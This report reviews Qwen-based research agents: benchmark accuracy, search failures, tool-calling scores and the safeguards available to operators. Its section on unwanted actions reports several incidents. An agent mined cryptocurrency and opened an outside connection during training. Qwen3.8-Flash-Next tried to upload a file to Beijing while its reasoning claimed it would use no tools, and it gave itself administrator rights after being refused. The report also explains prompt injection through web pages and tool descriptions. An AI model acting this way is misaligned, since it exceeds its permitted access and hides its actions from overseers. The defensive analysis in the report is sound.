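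The researchers chose questions on which two other agents had hallucinated heavily, so these error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The test is more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often an ordinary report is wrong. Each agent's results differed between the two runs on at most three of the 50 questions, but Qwen was consistent largely because it failed the same questions both times.

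### Poor searches and failure to stop

Wrong answers often begin with a bad search. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FINDER* using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general Qwen model about the same size as Tongyi DeepResearch. (Their FINDER is a method for improving agents and is unrelated to OPPO's benchmark.) They used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so changes to the live web could not affect the results.

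The model answered 26% of 630 questions correctly. In 311 cases, about two-thirds of its failures, the main cause was searching for the wrong thing or failing to retrieve the right documents. In another 89, it managed the process badly, for instance by continuing to search when it should have answered. It sometimes ran 20 or 30 searches to verify an answer and then never gave one.

The researchers then let the model practise on 100 other questions. They compared its successful and failed attempts at the same question and turned the differences into short written lessons. One common lesson was to search for the rarest clue first instead of putting every clue into one query. Another was to stop after a single confirming search. With 12 of these lessons in its prompt, the model's accuracy rose to 46%. It corrected 140 earlier mistakes but missed 19 questions it had previously answered correctly.

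On the 140 questions it newly solved, the model ran almost exactly as many searches as before but repeated itself much less. Many of its failures thus came from using the search tool badly rather than lacking the ability to answer. This is encouraging for developers because they can change a prompt without retraining the model. But the gain may not carry over to other search engines, because the researchers tested the lessons on the same one. They also ran each configuration only once and relied on a single language model to classify the failures.

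An agent can reach a correct answer through faulty research. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 trajectories and found errors in 36.9% of those that ended with the right answer. They counted only errors that affected the path to the answer, such as treating an unproven guess as a fact, and ignored harmless dead ends. Errors were more common when the agent chose between candidates or wrote its final answer than when it searched.

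The agents in this study used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, not Alibaba's models. Tongyi DeepResearch probably has the same weakness, because it was trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

### Tool-calling scores

Business agents may have to choose among many more tools than the handful that research agents use. For Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba reported 75.0% on BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and 76.4% on MCP-Atlas, which tests how well it uses tools connected through MCP. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, lists both figures and gives MCP-Atlas scores of 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 75.3% for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Applied (2026), another vendor's blog, most published comparisons set Qwen3.7-Max against an older Claude model, which makes Qwen3.7-Max look stronger.

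The model lost about a quarter of the marks on each test. Malformed requests are easy to catch, but ordinary software will carry out a correctly formatted request that has the wrong date or account number.

### Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max

Alibaba emphasises long autonomous work in its newest flagships. According to Fortune (2026), the company described Qwen3.8-Max as a model that "self-evolves through feedback loops". The company's examples included building a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) that upgrades itself, and refining a research method over a series of experiments. The Qwen team also published high benchmark scores. The Decoder lists 93 on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce AI research papers, and 86.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 88.8.

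A showcase is evidence that the model has completed a task at least once, in conditions its developer chose. Unlike a benchmark, it doesn't give a success rate, which matters because results vary between runs, as described above. In a task that lasts for days, an early mistake also has many more chances to spoil later work.

Outside rankings support part of Alibaba's case. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Qwen3.8-Max first in its Agentic Index on 6 August 2026, with 55.4 points. It beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and the previous best score by a Chinese model was 50.1, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单：阿里Qwen3.8Agentic能力得分全球第一*. The model trailed several proprietary models and Kimi K3 in overall intelligence. It also used more tokens than its rivals, so each task cost more than its low price per token suggested, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains.

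Qwen4-Max largely fixed the cost problem. On Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell by 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis found a cost reduction of about 67% on its own tests, along with a nine-point rise in its overall intelligence index. The article also puts the model sixth in Code Arena's web development ranking, just behind GPT-6 Astra and just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

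Alibaba's own results for Qwen4-Max are mixed. The model came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks in its launch post, according to PyTorchKR. Stan, citing an analysis of Alibaba's charts by the business site FourWeekMBA, gives the results of two coding tests:

| Test | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

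The 1.5-point lead on DeepSWE is small enough that repeated runs could reverse it. The deficit on Terminal-Bench is much larger, and it is more believable because Alibaba published it. A company choosing an agent for command-line work therefore has good reason to try Kimi K3.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 first, even though Qwen4-Max matches or beats them on some other coding tasks. Qwen4-Max is not necessarily worse at the command line than Qwen3.8-Max, whose score of 86.6 came from an older version of Terminal-Bench.

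## What unwanted actions have been reported, and what safeguards exist?

Besides giving wrong or badly sourced answers, an agent that can run programs and connect to other computers can do things nobody asked for. Researchers have reported two such cases involving Qwen models, one during development work by an Alibaba-linked team and the other in a rival company's security test.

### Cryptocurrency mining by an agent in development

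ROME is a freely available agent for programming and other computer tasks. An Alibaba-affiliated group, the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, built it on a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model and described it in *Let It Flow* (2025). During development, an agent used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud, which could have given an outsider access. Neither action was part of the agent's instructions or necessary for its task.

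Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. The training metrics had shown no sign of a problem. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

In response, the team built training tasks with traps, such as a code-editing task that the agent might be able to finish faster by changing protected system files. The team then used examples of agents completing such tasks safely in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model, but the team's own account of its response covers only the training data.

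It is unclear whether ROME was the agent responsible. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describes it in a chapter on preparing training data. Other language models produced many of the example trajectories in that data.

The cause is also unclear. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that the training data may have included material about mining. In sfv's discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that the outside connection would be very useful to an attacker but of little use to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud. The matching times do not rule this out, because the agent's own commands could have installed the package.

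A later post on X by an account called FutureLab2025, which readers attributed to Alibaba, said the agent was supposed to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to investigate. This would explain the mining, but the post also said that everything happened inside an isolated sandbox with no outside effects, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a connection to an external computer.

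### An attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August as a preview of the Qwen4 design. Cohere was running the model through a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads.

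*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model first listed the files in a temporary folder, read the network settings and checked which file-transfer tools its machine had. It then tried to send a short placeholder string to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The attempt failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

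Cohere put the rate of this behaviour below one in 100,000 calls to the model. For a service making ten million calls a week, the upper limit is therefore:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 attempts a week

The true number could be far lower. A company making 10,000 calls a week would expect fewer than one attempt every ten weeks. Both figures depend on the agent doing similar work to Cohere's with similar tools, since a model that can't run commands or reach the network can't upload anything.

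林 (2026) reports in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was most troubled that the model's reasoning gave no sign of what it was about to do. A safety system that monitored only the reasoning would have missed the attempted upload. A check on the model's commands could have caught it, because the upload command had to include a destination.

### The dispute over Cohere's finding

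Cohere presents the incident as a warning to companies that run open-weight models on their own servers. It is right that self-hosting does not by itself prevent data from leaving a company's systems, though many of these companies assume it does. Model weights cannot send data by themselves, but an agent built on them can use any network access its operator provides. This is also true of American models and Cohere's own.

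Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers who responded to the announcement thought it was much more likely to be left over from training. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains how training could produce it unintentionally. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks. If those environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud servers, a model could learn to save files there by default.

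After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw records of its tests and a script for repeating them. One initial sceptic who examined the records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions.

The incident also fits a habit left over from training better than it fits espionage. The model tried to send a placeholder rather than anything valuable, and a tool for stealing data would be of little use if it rarely worked and left a plain record in the logs. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing what Alibaba trained the model on. The company has disclosed little about this in the past, and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scored it 0 on explaining how it acquired the data for its Qwen3 models. The cause makes little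 practical difference, though, to a business whose files end up on someone else's server.

Critics also objected to how Cohere searched for a trigger. Cohere wrote the beginning of a network command and had the model complete it hundreds of times, a technique called prefilling. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model chose an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although its sandbox had none to find. After Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

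The critics have a point, because a download command needs an address and the model could be expected to supply one. This accounts for most of the increase in watchlist addresses. They made up about one in eight of all web addresses before Cohere added the option (0.5 out of 4) and one in four afterwards (23 out of 92), so their share roughly doubled, a much smaller increase than the rise from 0.5% to 23%. These percentages don't measure how often the model would begin such a command on its own.

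However, Cohere says the original upload attempt happened without prefilling, so prefilling cannot explain it. In a separate offline test, the model tried an operation that required administrator rights. When the system refused, the model used a workaround to give itself those rights within a private part of the system.

Cohere has a commercial interest because it sells competing models to businesses and governments, and its post promotes them. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that many developers on X thought the experiment was flawed and that Cohere had a conflict of interest. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang acknowledged that the company's own models pick up strange habits in training and sometimes get "really creative" in trying to escape their sandboxes. Since Cohere published its records, its commercial interest is a weak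 reason to doubt that the attempt took place. It is a better reason to be cautious about any suggestion that Qwen is unusually dangerous, since Cohere did not report the same test on other companies' models.

AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) notes that neither Cohere's post nor the report by the news site TechCrunch includes a response from Alibaba.

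### Instructions hidden in web pages

An agent can also take unwanted actions because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material the agent reads. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as parts of the same input, and it has no completely reliable way to identify which parts it should follow. If a page contains an instruction for AI agents to ignore their task and recommend a certain product, the model may follow it, even if the instruction is invisible to human visitors.

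Web research agents are especially exposed to planted instructions because they read many pages from sources their users don't know. Tongyi DeepResearch has some accidental protection because a separate model summarises each page and may leave the instruction out. However, that model may also repeat the instruction or follow it. Context management could make the problem worse, because an instruction copied into the agent's running report can influence every later step.

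The harm an agent can do depends on its tools. With only its standard tools, Tongyi DeepResearch cannot send an email or make a payment, so the most likely harm is a misleading answer. The risk is greater when a developer connects the agent to private documents, because a search query or web address can leak their contents. An agent that can also place orders or change a database could do more direct harm.

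The ROME team's new training data covered this kind of attack. Its testing system planted instructions in the prompt, the files of a software project and the descriptions of tools. Tool descriptions matter to anyone who connects an agent to MCP servers written by strangers, because the model reads them before it calls any tool. The team wanted the agent to choose safe actions in these situations, but its account of the new data does not include how often the trained agent resisted the planted instructions.

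None of the benchmarks in Tongyi Lab's published results for Tongyi DeepResearch tests resistance to hidden instructions, and none of the limitations the team lists concerns safety. The agent's training also gives no particular reason to expect resistance, because an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction but still answered correctly would receive the full reward.

### Harmful requests and Qwen4-Max's safety training

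Users sometimes ask agents for harmful help, such as with a cyberattack. Developers usually train chat models to refuse such requests, but Tongyi DeepResearch was not built on a chat model. It may have picked up some tendency to refuse from the models whose attempts it was trained to imitate. Developers should test this before offering the agent to the public.

Alibaba has said more about Qwen4-Max, which it launched three weeks after Cohere's announcement. Stan reports that the company removed training data aimed at improving the model's cyberattack skills but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

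Removing attack data from the training should make the model less helpful with the later steps of an attack, such as exploiting a flaw, but a model that is good at finding flaws in a company's own software can also find them in someone else's. Alibaba's description covers what went into the training. Measuring how often the finished model still helps with dangerous requests would require testing it.

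These measures also address a different problem from the one Cohere reported. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file while carrying out a legitimate defensive task, and no user had asked it for anything harmful. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents could still try the same kind of upload. The ROME team's categories are broader in this respect because one of them, controllability, requires an agent to stay within limits people have set and to take no irreversible action without explicit permission.

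### Safeguards in Model Studio and for downloaded models

Model Studio customers share responsibility for safety with Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's advice on read-only tools and human confirmation protects only customers who follow it. A human check is easy to add to a workflow application, but in an agent application, leaving out dangerous tools or limiting the permissions of the agent's account is more dependable.

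Someone who downloads a model takes over most of Alibaba's share:

| Safeguard | Model on Alibaba's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the model | In the model, but further training can weaken or remove it |
| Filtering of requests and replies | Alibaba can do this centrally | Only if the operator adds it |
| Tool permissions and human approval | The customer sets these for their own tools | The operator sets these |
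| Limits on network access | Alibaba's job for tools it runs, the customer's for the rest | The operator's job |
| Correcting or withdrawing a faulty model | Alibaba can do this for everyone | Each operator has to replace their own copy |

Qwen4-Max cannot be downloaded, so its users cannot remove its safety training. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is open, and anyone who has downloaded it will keep the version that Cohere tested until they replace it. According to Bot Mutiny, Cohere cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and a correction by Alibaba would not automatically reach any of those either.

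Running a model privately also has safety advantages. Prompts and documents need not go to Alibaba, and the operator can impose stricter controls than a cloud service would. In Cohere's test, for example, cutting off internet access stopped the upload without anyone having to understand or retrain the model.

Zhang advises treating an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet. According to 林's summary, the security organisation OWASP recommends that operators give agents narrow permissions, have people supervise important actions, and test the system with deliberate attacks. It also recommends developing agents in isolated environments and allowing connections only to approved destinations.

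At most companies, a list of approved destinations would have blocked the upload to Beijing. A company that stores its own files with Alibaba Cloud should approve only its own storage, because approving the whole service could let the upload through.

This approach is harder to apply to a research agent, which is useful because it can visit unfamiliar websites. The operator can still separate the agent's tools by routing searches and page visits through a service that records each request and running the Python interpreter without an internet connection. Confidential files are safest with a different agent that cannot browse the web.

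Network limits also need checking once they are in place. ROCK, the ROME team's software for managing sandboxes, can restrict each sandbox's network access, but in describing the mining, the team doesn't say whether those restrictions were active. The team found the problem because a separate firewall flagged the traffic, and it traced the alerts to an agent using its records of the agent's tool calls. A company that runs a downloaded model needs both firewall and tool-call records, and someone to read the alerts.
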